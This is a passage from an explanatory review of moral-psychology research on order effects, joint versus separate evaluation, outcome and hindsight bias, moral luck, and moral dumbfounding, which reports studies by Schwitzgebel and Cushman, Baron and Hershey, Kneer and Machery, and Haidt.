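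Half of the participants were told to reflect, consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 seconds for the other participants, and were more likely to rate the two cases differently. But the order of the cases affected their ratings just as much as it affected the other participants' ratings.

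Order effects were no smaller among philosophers who were familiar with trolley problems and the doctrine of double effect (77% of the philosophers), those who said they had held a stable opinion on them before the study (40%), or those who considered themselves experts on them (20%) than among other philosophers. Among specialists in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases the same when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that their judgments are more stable.

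Framing also affected the philosophers' answers to problems like Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic. On the first such problem they saw, 79% chose the risky program under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Participants then answered a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their choices moved closer to an even split. This is further evidence against Mandel's "at least" reading, which should affect answers to the second problem as much as answers to the first.

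The new study did not reproduce the effect on principles. Among philosophers, 59% of those who saw Switch first and 62% of those who saw it second supported the doctrine of double effect. The new study differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original, too few for a useful comparison. Even so, the evidence that case order changes philosophers' principles is now much weaker than the evidence that it changes their verdicts on cases.

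### What the critics say

The philosopher Regina Rini finds it puzzling that experts show order effects. Peter Singer has written for decades about whether someone who would save a drowning child must also give to the global poor. If asked, he could simply remember his answer. Philosophers who know the trolley cases should also remember their answers, and the order of the questions should not change what they remember. Rini suspects that those whose answers shifted had never formed an opinion or had never had a stable one. That would do little harm to philosophy as long as they did not build theories on those intuitions.

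The 2015 study asked about familiarity and stability partly to address an early version of this criticism. Philosophers who claimed stable opinions shifted as much as the others, so they do not seem to know whether their own judgments are stable. Rini replies that professionals may be reluctant to call their opinions unstable in a questionnaire, so the question may not have separated philosophers with stable opinions from those without. That is possible, but there is still no evidence that the reliable group exists.

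Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood object that a changed verdict might reflect something people learned along the way, because most studies ask for a verdict on each case before showing the next. They add that perception has order effects too, and we don't stop trusting our eyes because of them. Sometimes order is informative, since a smile followed by a frown means something different from a frown followed by a smile.

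Schwitzgebel answers that experts are unlikely to learn anything new about trolley problems from a short questionnaire. This is convincing for philosophers, but less so for laypeople, who may be meeting Footbridge for the first time. He agrees that whether order effects discredit a source of evidence depends on how large and common they are. He and Cushman found them in every type of case they tried, and the effects typically shifted 10% to 20% of opinions, though he accepts that two studies by the same team are limited evidence.

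Horvath and Wiegmann tested whether expertise protects against a wider range of effects, though not order effects. Besides the shark story and the disease-style problem, their five tests included one based on the decoy effect, in which adding an irrelevant option changes how people judge the others. Across all five, the effects were somewhat smaller in moral philosophers than in laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. They point out that nobody could have predicted without data that philosophers would do better in the shark story, so philosophers cannot assume that their training protects them in a particular case.

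### The order of facts within a case

Order effects can also occur within a single story. Leloup and colleagues gave 37 students 64 short stories about everyday accidents and attempts to cause harm. In one, Steve puts a heavy box on a shelf above Nathan. Some versions described what Steve expected to happen before saying whether the shelf broke, and others reversed the order. The text then disappeared, and participants had four seconds to assign between 0 and 6 punishment tokens.

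Each fact had more influence when it came last. When Steve expected the shelf to break but it held, stories of this kind received an average of 3.31 tokens if his intention came last and 3.02 if the harmless outcome came last. When he expected no harm but Nathan got hurt, the averages were 1.32 with the innocent intention last and 1.50 with the injury last. This second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both shifts were small, and the short time limit may have increased them. Intention mattered far more than outcome in either order.

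The order of questions had a larger effect. In a second experiment with 62 students, some rated how wrong the behavior was in one set of stories, then how much punishment it deserved in another set. Others rated punishment first. For accidental harm, the average punishment rating was 2.36 when students rated punishment first and 1.59 when they rated wrongness first. Ratings of wrongness did not depend on the order.

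Leloup and colleagues explain this with the same idea of ambiguity. Judgments of wrongness depend mostly on intention, but when people judge punishment, they must decide how much weight to give the outcome. If they have just judged wrongness, they keep focusing on intention. The result shows that an asymmetric effect can arise without trolley cases or a shocking first case, which makes emotion a less plausible general explanation.

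Real judges may also be susceptible to order effects. Leloup and colleagues cite a mock trial in which judges watched testimony about a traffic accident. The judges condemned the defendant less often when an independent eyewitness for the defense testified last.

### The order of legal cases

Order effects are a particular concern for courts because an early decision can become a precedent for later ones. If that decision depended on which case happened to come up first, later courts may repeat a result that arose by chance. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, tested for order effects in five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all of them laypeople.

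In the first study, 199 people imagined being a judge. A hospital patient wanted to end his life on the premises so that his organs could save two others, and he and the hospital asked the court whether this would be lawful. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one version and long-term depression in the other. In the multiple sclerosis case, 62% granted the request when they judged that case first, but only 39% did when they judged it after the depression case. Most people refused the request in the depression case in either order. Trolley problems produce the same pattern in a less realistic setting.

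In the second study, participants acted as jurors in a murder trial based on a real case from 1884, in which shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a cabin boy. In the "apprentice" version, the captain and the mate secretly decide to kill the apprentice while he sleeps. In the "captain" version, all three sailors agree to draw lots, and the captain loses. People judged the captain version more leniently, but judging it first made them harsher toward the apprentice's killers, rather than more lenient, as they would have been if they had carried their verdict over. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average rating of how reasonable the killers' defense was fell from 51.5 to 36.2. A third study found the same shift, with convictions rising from 71% to 92%.

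A wish to be consistent cannot explain this, because the second answer moved away from the first. Perhaps the captain version made people realize that the sailors could have drawn lots. Troop and Lagnado tested this by having a prosecutor mention drawing lots without showing jurors the captain version. The conviction rate was 75%, not significantly different from the original 71%. In another study, the prosecutor told the story of the whaling ship *Essex*, whose starving survivors drew lots. That raised the share of jurors who thought of a fairer procedure from 9% to 37%, but it hardly affected their verdicts. Letting students discuss the case in small groups made no difference either.

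These results count against the idea that the first case works simply by supplying information, but they do not rule it out, since most jurors who heard about the *Essex* still did not mention a fairer procedure when asked what the sailors could have done. Judging the captain's case themselves may also have given jurors a standard of comparison, and secretly killing the weakest sailor looks worse beside a fair lottery than it does alone. If so, jurors were responding to a real moral difference between the cases, but the apprentice's killers would still receive a harsher verdict because of a case they had no part in.

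### Judging two acts side by side

In the studies so far, people judged one case at a time, which researchers call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, people consider the options together. Switching between the two can change preferences even in ordinary decisions. When people see job offers one at a time, they tend to rate a job that pays them and their peers $75,000 more highly than one that pays them $85,000 and their peers $95,000, but they tend to prefer the higher salary when they see both offers together.

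Barak-Corren, Bazerman and colleagues (2017), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, applied this method to trolley problems with 300 online participants. One group could divert a trolley, killing one person to save three. Another could drop a man through a trapdoor, killing him to save five. A third group faced both emergencies at once and could do nothing or take one action, as there wasn't time for both. In separate evaluation, 75.5% of the first group chose to divert the trolley and 41% of the second chose to drop the man. In the third group, which evaluated the options jointly, only 18% chose to divert the trolley, 45% chose to drop the man and 37% did nothing.

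This looks like a dramatic change of mind, but part of it follows from the design. Suppose that everyone willing to drop the man is also willing to divert the trolley, and that anyone willing to do either prefers to save more lives. Even if nobody's views changed, the people who approved of both actions would have to pick one, and they would choose to save five:

| Choice | Expected in joint evaluation if views stay the same | Observed in joint evaluation |
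|---|---|---|
| Drop the man, saving five | 41% | 45% |
| Divert the trolley, saving three | 34.5% | 18% |
| Do nothing | 24.5% | 37% |

On these assumptions, joint evaluation itself accounts for about 16 points of the 57-point fall in the share choosing to divert. With around 100 people in each group, a 16-point gap is only just statistically significant.

People who accept the doctrine of double effect naturally choose to divert the trolley, because the death is a side effect. Barak-Corren and colleagues explain the remaining change by arguing that people find this principle hard to put into words. When a direct comparison forces them to look for a reason, they tend to fall back on a simpler one, either saving the most lives or doing no harm. In later experiments that required participants to choose one of the two harmful actions, they preferred the one that saved more lives.

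### Rankings that depend on the method of asking

Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024), in *Moral preference reversals*, provide stronger evidence of a reversal because they had people rate the actions, which doesn't require giving one up. In six studies with 719 participants, they compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. People rated the direct killing as worse when they evaluated the actions separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they evaluated them together. The reversal appeared both when different people used the two formats and when the same people used both.

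Landy and colleagues also compared ratings and choices with a third method, matching, in which people adjust one option until it is as good as the other. Suppose that killing a man directly would save five people, and killing him indirectly would save three. Anna is asked how many people the direct killing would have to save to be morally equal to the indirect one, and she says four. Since it would save five, her answer implies that the direct killing is the better act. But if asked which act is better, she may well choose the indirect one. In the studies, people favored the direct killing more often when matching than when choosing or rating.

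Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, found similar reversals in a more familiar setting. Across three studies, 500 laypeople judged pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other gave patients a better quality of life. They gave effectiveness more priority in matching than in choices or ratings, and more when they saw the treatments together than when they saw them one after the other.

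These results violate procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking. They are a problem for anyone who treats ratings and pairwise choices as interchangeable measures of moral opinion, including developers who use such answers to train AI systems. The same people could give one policy a higher rating when they judge two policies separately, but choose the other when asked to pick between them.

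Joint evaluation gives people more information, but it is not necessarily more reliable. It is hard to judge how good it is to save three lives without another option for comparison. However, a comparison may also exaggerate whatever difference is easiest to see, and the difference between five lives and three is easier to see than the moral difference between a means and a side effect. Comparing options also doesn't guarantee a single answer, since matching and choice both involve comparing two options and can still disagree. By using more than one format in a survey, researchers can at least see which rankings depend on the format.

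People's choices can still be orderly within one format. *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a test of whether moral choices are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The choices of all 28 participants were compatible with a single transitive ranking plus random error, although a model that allowed only low error rates fitted poorly. This suggests that repeated pairwise choices can recover a stable ranking from noisy answers, but it does not show that ratings would produce the same ranking.

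### When people can reconsider

Inconsistent first answers would matter less if people corrected them when given the chance. *Fallible but improvable* compares three ways of asking people to reconsider pairs of morally equivalent cases: judging the cases separately again, judging them together, and judging them together after being prompted to assess their own consistency. Its main finding is that repeated evaluation reduces inconsistency. This is encouraging, but people can become consistent by changing the better of their two answers instead of the worse one.

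People also have to notice that their judgments are inconsistent. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 814 and 1,623 people in the United Kingdom, in which participants recognized inconsistency more readily in other people's judgments than in their own. Criticism from someone else may therefore work better than private reflection, which would fit the finding that the 15-second delay did not help the philosophers.

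Many people's moral verdicts are fairly stable. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, repeatedly gave 179 people a modified version of Footbridge while the number of lives at stake rose or fell. Most gave the same verdict throughout. The other 24.6% either changed their verdict once the number passed some threshold or changed it at different points depending on whether the number was rising or falling. Only the second pattern is an order effect, since a person can consistently accept a sacrifice for a thousand lives but not for five. At most a quarter of the participants therefore gave verdicts that depended on the order.

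Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell see order effects as a hopeful sign. They argue that people who judge Switch more harshly after Footbridge have noticed that the cases are alike and reasoned their way to consistency, and that the same kind of reasoning has helped drive moral progress, such as the growing acceptance of gay people. Rehren and Blunden reply that none of the order studies Kumar and Campbell cite was designed to test such reasoning, and that other explanations fit the results. They also note that the shift in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 study was only about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the 2015 study, ratings of Switch shifted by a full point, which is still much less than the change from thinking slavery just to thinking it unjust.

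Simple anchoring, in which an earlier number or answer pulls later ones toward it even if it is irrelevant, does not explain these results. It should pull judgments of Footbridge toward those of Switch about as strongly as the reverse, and it should have made jurors more lenient toward the apprentice's killers, but neither happened. Merely trying to match the previous answer would have the same two effects, so it does not explain the results either.

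A better test would let people revise their first verdict after seeing both cases. The usual order experiments do not use such revisions, and Wiegmann and colleagues deliberately prevented participants from changing earlier answers. If people learn something relevant about Switch from Footbridge, those who judged Switch first should judge it more harshly once they have read both cases, and should end up agreeing with those who judged Footbridge first. If the first case only creates a mood or an anchor, the two groups should still disagree after both have had the chance to revise.

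## How outcomes and hindsight change judgments of conduct

Unlike wording and order, which are part of how a case is presented, an outcome is part of what happened, so it is less obvious that people should ignore it when judging conduct. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, give the example of Sally and John, who each drink too much at a bar and drive home. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies. John, who drank just as much, gets home safely. Philosophers have often assumed that people will blame Sally more, even though the only difference between the two drivers was outside their control.

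People may judge Sally more harshly because of outcome bias, which means judging a decision better or worse because of results the decider could not have known. Someone with this bias may agree that both drivers took the same risk and still rate Sally's decision as worse. Another possible cause is hindsight bias, in which people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was. Someone with hindsight bias may judge drivers only by the risks they take, but think after the accident that Sally's trip was more dangerous than John's.

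The problem of moral luck is whether results beyond a person's control should affect how much blame they deserve. Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams made this philosophical question famous around 1980. It is puzzling because two plausible ideas conflict. One, which Kneer and Machery call the Control Principle, is that people are responsible only for what they control. The other, the Difference Intuition, is that Sally deserves more blame than John. Any extra blame for Sally is a mistake if the Control Principle is right, but she may deserve some of it if the principle is wrong.

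### Good decisions that end badly

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and increase his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

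Operating is a reasonable choice on these numbers, even though the man dies. He can expect ten more years without surgery. With it, he has a 92% chance of fifteen years and an 8% chance of none, for an average of 13.8 years.

The students rated each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 meaning that the opposite decision would have been equally good. The instructions reminded them to evaluate the decision itself and the quality of thinking behind it. Seven pairs of cases differed only in their outcome:

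| Decision | Who decided | Average after success | Average after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Heart surgery | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Liver surgery | Physician | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Liver surgery | Patient | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Ordering a useless test | Physician | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| Choosing between two equally good tests, result "disease A" | Physician | −0.07 | −1.30 |
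| Choosing between two equally good tests, result "disease B" | Physician | −0.22 | −1.35 |

On average, students rated a decision 0.70 points higher when it turned out well. They rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and both the same in 46%. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which would have hidden some of the bias.

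Baron and Hershey had students rate a physician's choice between two tests. The tests' error rates were set so that neither test was better, so the correct rating was 0. Students gave ratings close to 0 when the later treatment worked and well below 0 when it failed. This suggests that failure lowers ratings more than success raises them, although no group rated the decisions without learning the outcome.

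Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count in such ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still gave higher ratings after successes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, yet their ratings differed by an average of 0.72 points, about the same as everyone else's.

Baron and Hershey later found the same effect with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, which ruled out the explanation that the students suspected the physician had overlooked something. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also changed their opinion of his thinking when he took the $200. They rated that decision at 15.1 when he learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when he learned that it would have won.

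In another experiment, the outcome outweighed evidence of good judgment. Each of 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for them both, and that each of them would win $20 when a red card was drawn. The classmate first chose a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to an ordinary deck. A red card from the mystery deck is a reason to choose it again and a black card is a reason to switch, so the classmate who lost both times had made the better second choice. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them again and 1 became less willing. After two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

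### A larger test of the surgery case

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, then repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*). They changed the design from within-subjects to between-subjects, so no participant had an earlier rating to repeat.

The physician's decision averaged 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure (d = 1.10). The patient's own decision averaged 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). The corresponding effects in 1988 were d = 0.53 and d = 0.21, but d values from the two designs are not directly comparable. The rating scale was the same, however, and the gap grew from 0.90 to 1.36 points for the physician and from 0.25 to 0.86 points for the patient. Even so, people on average still approved of the operation after the man had died.

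Part of the increase may come from a new comprehension check. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer several questions about the story correctly, including whether the operation had succeeded. This ensured that they had read the story but also drew their attention to the outcome.

Participants' explanations suggest one way that outcomes change ratings. Some people raised ethical concerns, mostly that the patient, not the physician, should decide about surgery. That objection is equally valid whether the surgery succeeds or fails. But among people who read that the physician had decided, 29 of 175 raised an ethical concern after the failure, compared with 16 of 177 after the success. Baron and Hershey had proposed that a bad outcome draws attention to arguments against a decision. Their tests supported this only in some types of case, so it is at best part of the explanation.

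The replication differed most from the original on whether people thought outcomes should count. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), the average answer was 4.44 after success and 4.20 after failure. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they also rated the decision higher after success than after failure (1.71 versus 0.96; d = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.08).

Most participants therefore broke no rule they accepted, which makes it harder to call their ratings mistaken by their own standards. They answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending the ratings they had just given. Others may have taken "the outcome" to include the risks that the physician had to consider beforehand. Baron and Hershey's argument does not depend on most people agreeing with it. Nobody can use an outcome to make a better choice before it happens,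 so when the odds are known, the outcome is not evidence of how well someone chose.

Outcome bias also appears outside surgery. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* reports it among 46 people who judged parents' decisions. The effect was significant in all four dilemmas, but its size varied. Aiyer and colleagues also cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow and uninformative one.

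The evidence is more mixed for explicitly ethical judgments. In *No Harm, No Foul* (2009), Francesca Gino, Don Moore and Max Bazerman found that people rated ethically questionable acts as less ethical when they led to harm, even if they had found the acts acceptable before learning the consequences. A 2010 paper by Gino, Lisa Shu and Bazerman reported that chance outcomes affect ethical judgments, especially when people know who the victim is. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* (2025), by Li, Moore and colleagues including Bazerman, did not reproduce the study's result in its main preregistered analysis. This does not undermine the surgery findings, but outcome effects on moral judgments need support from other research.

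### How a bad result makes someone look negligent

In an experiment on hindsight bias, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people descriptions of situations and asked how likely various outcomes were. As Baron and Hershey describe it, he told some of them what had happened and asked them to guess the estimates of people who did not know. They guessed higher probabilities for the reported outcome than uninformed people actually gave. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts in the description they considered relevant.

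Hindsight matters for blame because a negligent person is one who should have been aware of a risk but was not. After an accident, the risk looks larger, so it seems the person should have noticed it. A judge who cares only about foreseeable risk can therefore blame someone for bad luck.

Kneer and Machery tested this explanation with 566 people. In their story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone, believing he will wait. In one version he drowns, and in the other she finds him standing where she left him. Each person read one version and rated either how wrong it was to leave him or how much punishment she deserved, then answered questions about the risk.

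| Question | Average if the child drowned | Average if he was unharmed | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? (1–7) | 6.00 | 5.17 | 0.52 |
| How much punishment does she deserve? (1–7) | 4.60 | 3.15 | 0.76 |
| How probable was an accident? (0–100%) | 58.8% | 47.4% | 0.41 |
| Should she have believed that an accident was very likely? (1–7) | 5.72 | 5.18 | 0.30 |
| Did she believe that an accident was very likely? (1–7) | 2.61 | 2.50 | 0.06 |

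The outcome made the accident seem more probable and the mother more negligent, but it barely changed what people thought she had believed, so they were not simply projecting their own knowledge of the accident onto her. In a statistical analysis, perceived negligence accounted for part of the outcome's effect on judgments of wrongness and punishment. Perceived probability accounted for nearly all of the outcome's effect on perceived negligence.

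Kneer and Machery found a similar pattern among 254 people who read about a toymaker. He buys paint from a company that has had problems with lead, and he does not test it. In one version the paint poisons three children, and in the other it contains no lead. Once Kneer and Machery controlled for perceived risk and negligence, the outcome had no significant further effect on ratings of wrongness or blame, but it still had a clear effect on punishment.

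These analyses cannot establish what caused what. People gave their moral verdict before they estimated the risk, so those who had just condemned the mother may have exaggerated the danger to justify their verdict. An older study also complicates the explanation. Mitchell and Kalb (1981) had nurses read about colleagues' lapses, such as leaving a bed rail down. Those who read that the patient came to harm considered the harm more probable and the colleague more responsible. But among nurses who read the same outcome, those who thought harm was more probable did not assign significantly more responsibility.

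The roulette experiment shows that perceived risk can't explain every outcome effect, because everyone knew the odds. Foreseeability probably matters most in ordinary cases, where no one states the risk and people have to estimate it after the fact. Legal training may not prevent outcome effects. Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde found that outcomes influenced professional judges' conclusions about a person's state of mind.

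### Wrongness, blame and punishment

In a 2008 study, the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that outcomes strongly affected judgments of blame and punishment but only marginally affected judgments of wrongness and permissibility. He explained this with two mental processes, one that considers what the person believed and wanted and another that considers what harm the person caused. In his account, judgments of wrongness depend mainly on the first process, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both.

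It makes sense to distinguish judgments of wrongness from judgments of punishment because they serve different purposes. Before leaving the room, a parent could ask whether it is wrong to leave a child beside a bath, and at that point no outcome exists. Punishment comes afterward and may serve aims beyond measuring the person's fault, such as deterrence. Baron and Hershey add that it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, so punishing worse results more severely can be a sensible general rule. Most Western legal systems punish a reckless driver who kills someone more harshly than one who, by luck, kills no one.

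Kneer and Machery's results support Cushman on punishment but not on blame. The table shows how much outcomes affected the ratings of people who read only one version, and the share of people who read both versions and rated the two agents the same.

| Judgment | Effect on people who read one version (d), bath / toymaker | Same rating for both agents, bath / toymaker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 / 0.36 | 89% / 89% |
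| Blameworthiness | 0.39 / 0.33 | 87% / 83% |
| Punishment | 0.79 / 1.07 | 64% / 55% |

In Kneer and Machery's results, outcomes affected blameworthiness about as much as wrongness, and punishment at least twice as much as blameworthiness. Cushman suggested to them that their results might differ from his because he had asked about "blame" and they had asked who was "blameworthy". Unpublished work by other researchers seems to support this, with "blame" more sensitive to outcomes. In *No Harm, No Foul*, however, outcomes affected ratings of how ethical an act was about as much as they affected blame and punishment. The firmest conclusion is that outcomes affect judgments of punishment more than judgments of wrongness. Blame may be closer to either one, depending on how researchers ask about it.

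### Do people believe in moral luck?

The percentages in the table are Kneer and Machery's main evidence that most people reject moral luck. When the same people judged the lucky and the unlucky mother, more than 85% rated them as equally blameworthy. Of another 89 people who saw both stories, 87% agreed that the mothers should receive the same verdict for wrongness, 87% for blame and 52% for punishment.

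Kneer and Machery asked 121 people an abstract question about two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, when only one of them, by pure chance, causes a very bad result. About three quarters agreed that both deserve the same verdict on wrongness, blame and permissibility, and just over half agreed that they deserve the same punishment.

Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle largely disappears, because few people hold the Difference Intuition about blame. They regard the outcome effect that appears when people judge a case on its own as a performance error, a slip that does not reflect what people believe. They compare it to misreading "The old man the boat", which sounds ungrammatical until the reader notices that "man" is the verb.

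Their experiments may overstate the agreement. Participants always read the unlucky story first and then rated the two agents one after the other, so some may have repeated a number to look consistent. In earlier studies where people saw both outcomes, only about two thirds gave identical verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's work with philosophers showed that order can also affect verdicts on pairs of cases that differ only in luck. But most people also rejected moral luck in response to the abstract question, which did not involve rating two agents in turn.

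Moral luck might be real even if most people reject it. But the puzzle gets much of its force from the claim that blaming Sally more is a natural and widespread reaction that survives reflection. For wrongness and blame, the evidence is against that claim. For punishment, a large minority does treat the lucky and the unlucky differently, although a person can support this as a deterrent without thinking that the unlucky are worse people.

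### When an outcome is fair evidence

It is reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome when the decider knew things that the judge does not, because the outcome reveals something about the decision.

Suppose a hospital board knows that 80 of its 100 surgeons check carefully whether patients are fit for an operation, and 20 do not. Patients of careful surgeons die 5% of the time, and patients of careless surgeons 20% of the time. If each surgeon operates once, each group will lose about 4 patients. The board knows nothing else about a particular surgeon, so it should start with a 20% chance that she is careless. If her patient dies, it should raise that to 50%, since half of the deaths occur under careless surgeons. If her patient survives, it should lower the figure to about 17%, since 16 of the 92 survivors had careless surgeons.

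Suppose the board has read the patient's file and is already 98% sure that she was careful. A death should then raise its estimate of the chance that she was careless only from 2% to about 8%. If the board is certain about everything she knew and did, the death should not change its estimate at all. Baron and Hershey's participants were close to that certainty, because the instructions gave them the odds. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that some may not have believed the figures, but a losing spin of a fair roulette wheel seems to provide no evidence about a gambler's judgment.

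The story about the bath is different because it does not state the risk. Suppose a reader's best estimate of the risk is m, and the reader's uncertainty about it has a variance of v. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should rise to m + v/m after an accident and fall to m − v/(1 − m) if nothing happens. The gap between readers of the two versions should therefore be:

gap = v / (m(1 − m))

Kneer and Machery found a gap of 11.4 percentage points. Readers who started with an estimate of about 54% and a standard deviation of 17 points should differ by about that much after learning opposite outcomes. That much uncertainty about an unfamiliar child seems reasonable, so the gap alone is not proof of hindsight bias.

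But a larger risk does not always mean greater negligence. If the drowning suggests that the boy often climbed into things, his mother probably knew this and should have been more careful. If it suggests a danger that nobody could have noticed, it has no bearing on her negligence. Kneer and Machery point out that criminal law and most ethical theories define negligence by the risk at the time of the act, not by an estimate that takes the result into account.

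Asking people to compare both outcomes gives good evidence that most people reject moral luck, but weak evidence that they reason badly when they see only one outcome. In one version of the experiment, 140 people imagined two endings for a single toymaker, so they knew that he had the same information and was equally careless in both. They could therefore learn nothing more about him from the outcome. Someone who draws fair conclusions from outcomes should then give him the same verdict under both endings, and so should someone who has overcome hindsight bias.

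### Hiding the outcome from the judge

One remedy is to hide the outcome from the people who judge the decision. A hospital panel could read a patient's records up to the moment the physician decided to operate, without learning whether the patient survived. If the records contain everything the physician knew, this removes outcome bias and hindsight bias without depriving the panel of any information it needs to judge the decision.

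Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which journal reviewers received one of two versions of a fabricated manuscript, identical except for the results. The reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with positive findings. Some academic journals now avoid this problem by reviewing a study's methods before its results exist.

If the records are incomplete, hiding the outcome discards evidence. The board in the earlier example would keep its estimate of the chance of carelessness at 20% instead of raising it to 50%, as it should. Baron and Hershey note that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. For example, a physician can more easily leave a warning sign out of the notes than a patient's death.

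Outcomes also become more informative as they accumulate. If a surgeon in the same hospital loses 15 of 100 similar patients, the odds that she is careless are more than 100 to 1. A hospital could therefore use death rates to decide whose work to examine, and hide individual outcomes from the reviewers. The same trade-off arises whenever people can't see decisions and reward results instead, including when they train AI systems.

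A panel that needs to know the outcome can record a verdict before learning it. It should then change the verdict only if the outcome reveals something about what the decider knew or did. A milder version of this approach has some support. According to Aiyer and colleagues, a 2016 study by Ovul Sezer and others found that drawing attention to people's intentions before asking for an evaluation reduced outcome bias.

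Hiding the outcome from a hospital's review panel may not be enough. People seldom investigate decisions that turn out well, so the reviewers can guess that something went wrong. For the method to work, the hospital also has to send the panel files on patients who recovered.

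## Moral verdicts that people cannot give reasons for

Wording, order and outcomes can change a person's verdict on an act without changing the merits of the act. In moral dumbfounding, a person keeps their verdict even after losing their reasons for it and admitting that they have none left.

Signs that people cannot give reasons for some moral verdicts appeared in 1993, when Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues asked people in the United States and Brazil about offensive but harmless acts, such as a family eating its dog after a car had killed it. McHugh (2018), in *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!” Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, reports that some participants defended their verdict by repeating it: "Because it's wrong to eat your dog."

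### An interviewer who rebuts every reason

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) set out to elicit moral verdicts that people could not give reasons for. About 30 students at the University of Virginia took part. Lund University issued the study as a report, but it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

In the best-known story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on vacation from college, decide to have sex in a cabin in France. They use two forms of contraception. They enjoy the sex but decide not to do it again, and keeping it secret makes them feel closer. In another story, a laboratory assistant cooks and eats flesh from a donated body that the lab was about to discard. For comparison, the students also judged the Heinz dilemma, a standard test of moral reasoning about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife.

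An interviewer asked the students for their verdicts and reasons, then argued against the reasons. *Dumbfounded by the Facts?* (Kronqvist and Elgabsi, 2023) lists the replies that the incest story makes available. If a student worried about birth defects, the interviewer could point out that Julie and Mark used contraception. If the worry was emotional harm, both had consented and enjoyed the sex, and if it was their relationship, they had grown closer. Nobody else could be upset because nobody else knew. The story is also set in France, where consensual sex between close relatives is legal. The interviewer also told students that an act is not wrong just because it is disgusting.

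At first, 20% of the students said what Julie and Mark did was OK, and by the end 32% did. Many of the others dropped one argument after another but kept their verdict. Some admitted they could not explain it, and some made unsupported declarations such as "It's just wrong to do that!" The students defended their verdicts on Heinz much better. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt said some participants seemed flustered, while others, whom his student Scott Murphy called "comfortably dumbfounded", calmly said they couldn't explain their verdict.

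68% of the students still withheld approval at the end, but some of them may have had reasons, so the share who were dumbfounded may be lower. McHugh points out that the original study never reported how many participants it classified as dumbfounded, or which response would have qualified them.

### Intuition first, reasons afterward

In 2001, Haidt built a general theory, the social intuitionist model, from these results. Earlier psychologists, such as Lawrence Kohlberg, had mostly treated moral verdicts as the product of reasoning. In Haidt's model, someone who hears about Julie and Mark feels "a quick flash of revulsion" and immediately knows that the act is wrong. They look for reasons only afterward, to support the verdict they already have.

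The model is "social" because, in it, reasoning plays its main role in conversation. Anna's argument can change her friend's mind by making the friend see the case differently and have a new intuition. Haidt allowed that people sometimes reason their way to a new verdict alone, but thought this was rare.

Dumbfounding seems to support the model because people who base a verdict on reasons should give it up when those reasons are removed. This inference assumes that the interviewer removed the students' reasons, and most of the later dispute is about that assumption.

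Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) found in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that students who felt more disgust at the story were more likely to condemn the act. But disgust no longer significantly predicted condemnation once the analysis included whether students believed the siblings' relationship would survive unharmed. The study had only 53 students, so it is weak evidence that disgust plays no part. The result is also compatible with most of Haidt's model, since an intuition need not be a feeling of disgust.

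### Whether participants believed the story

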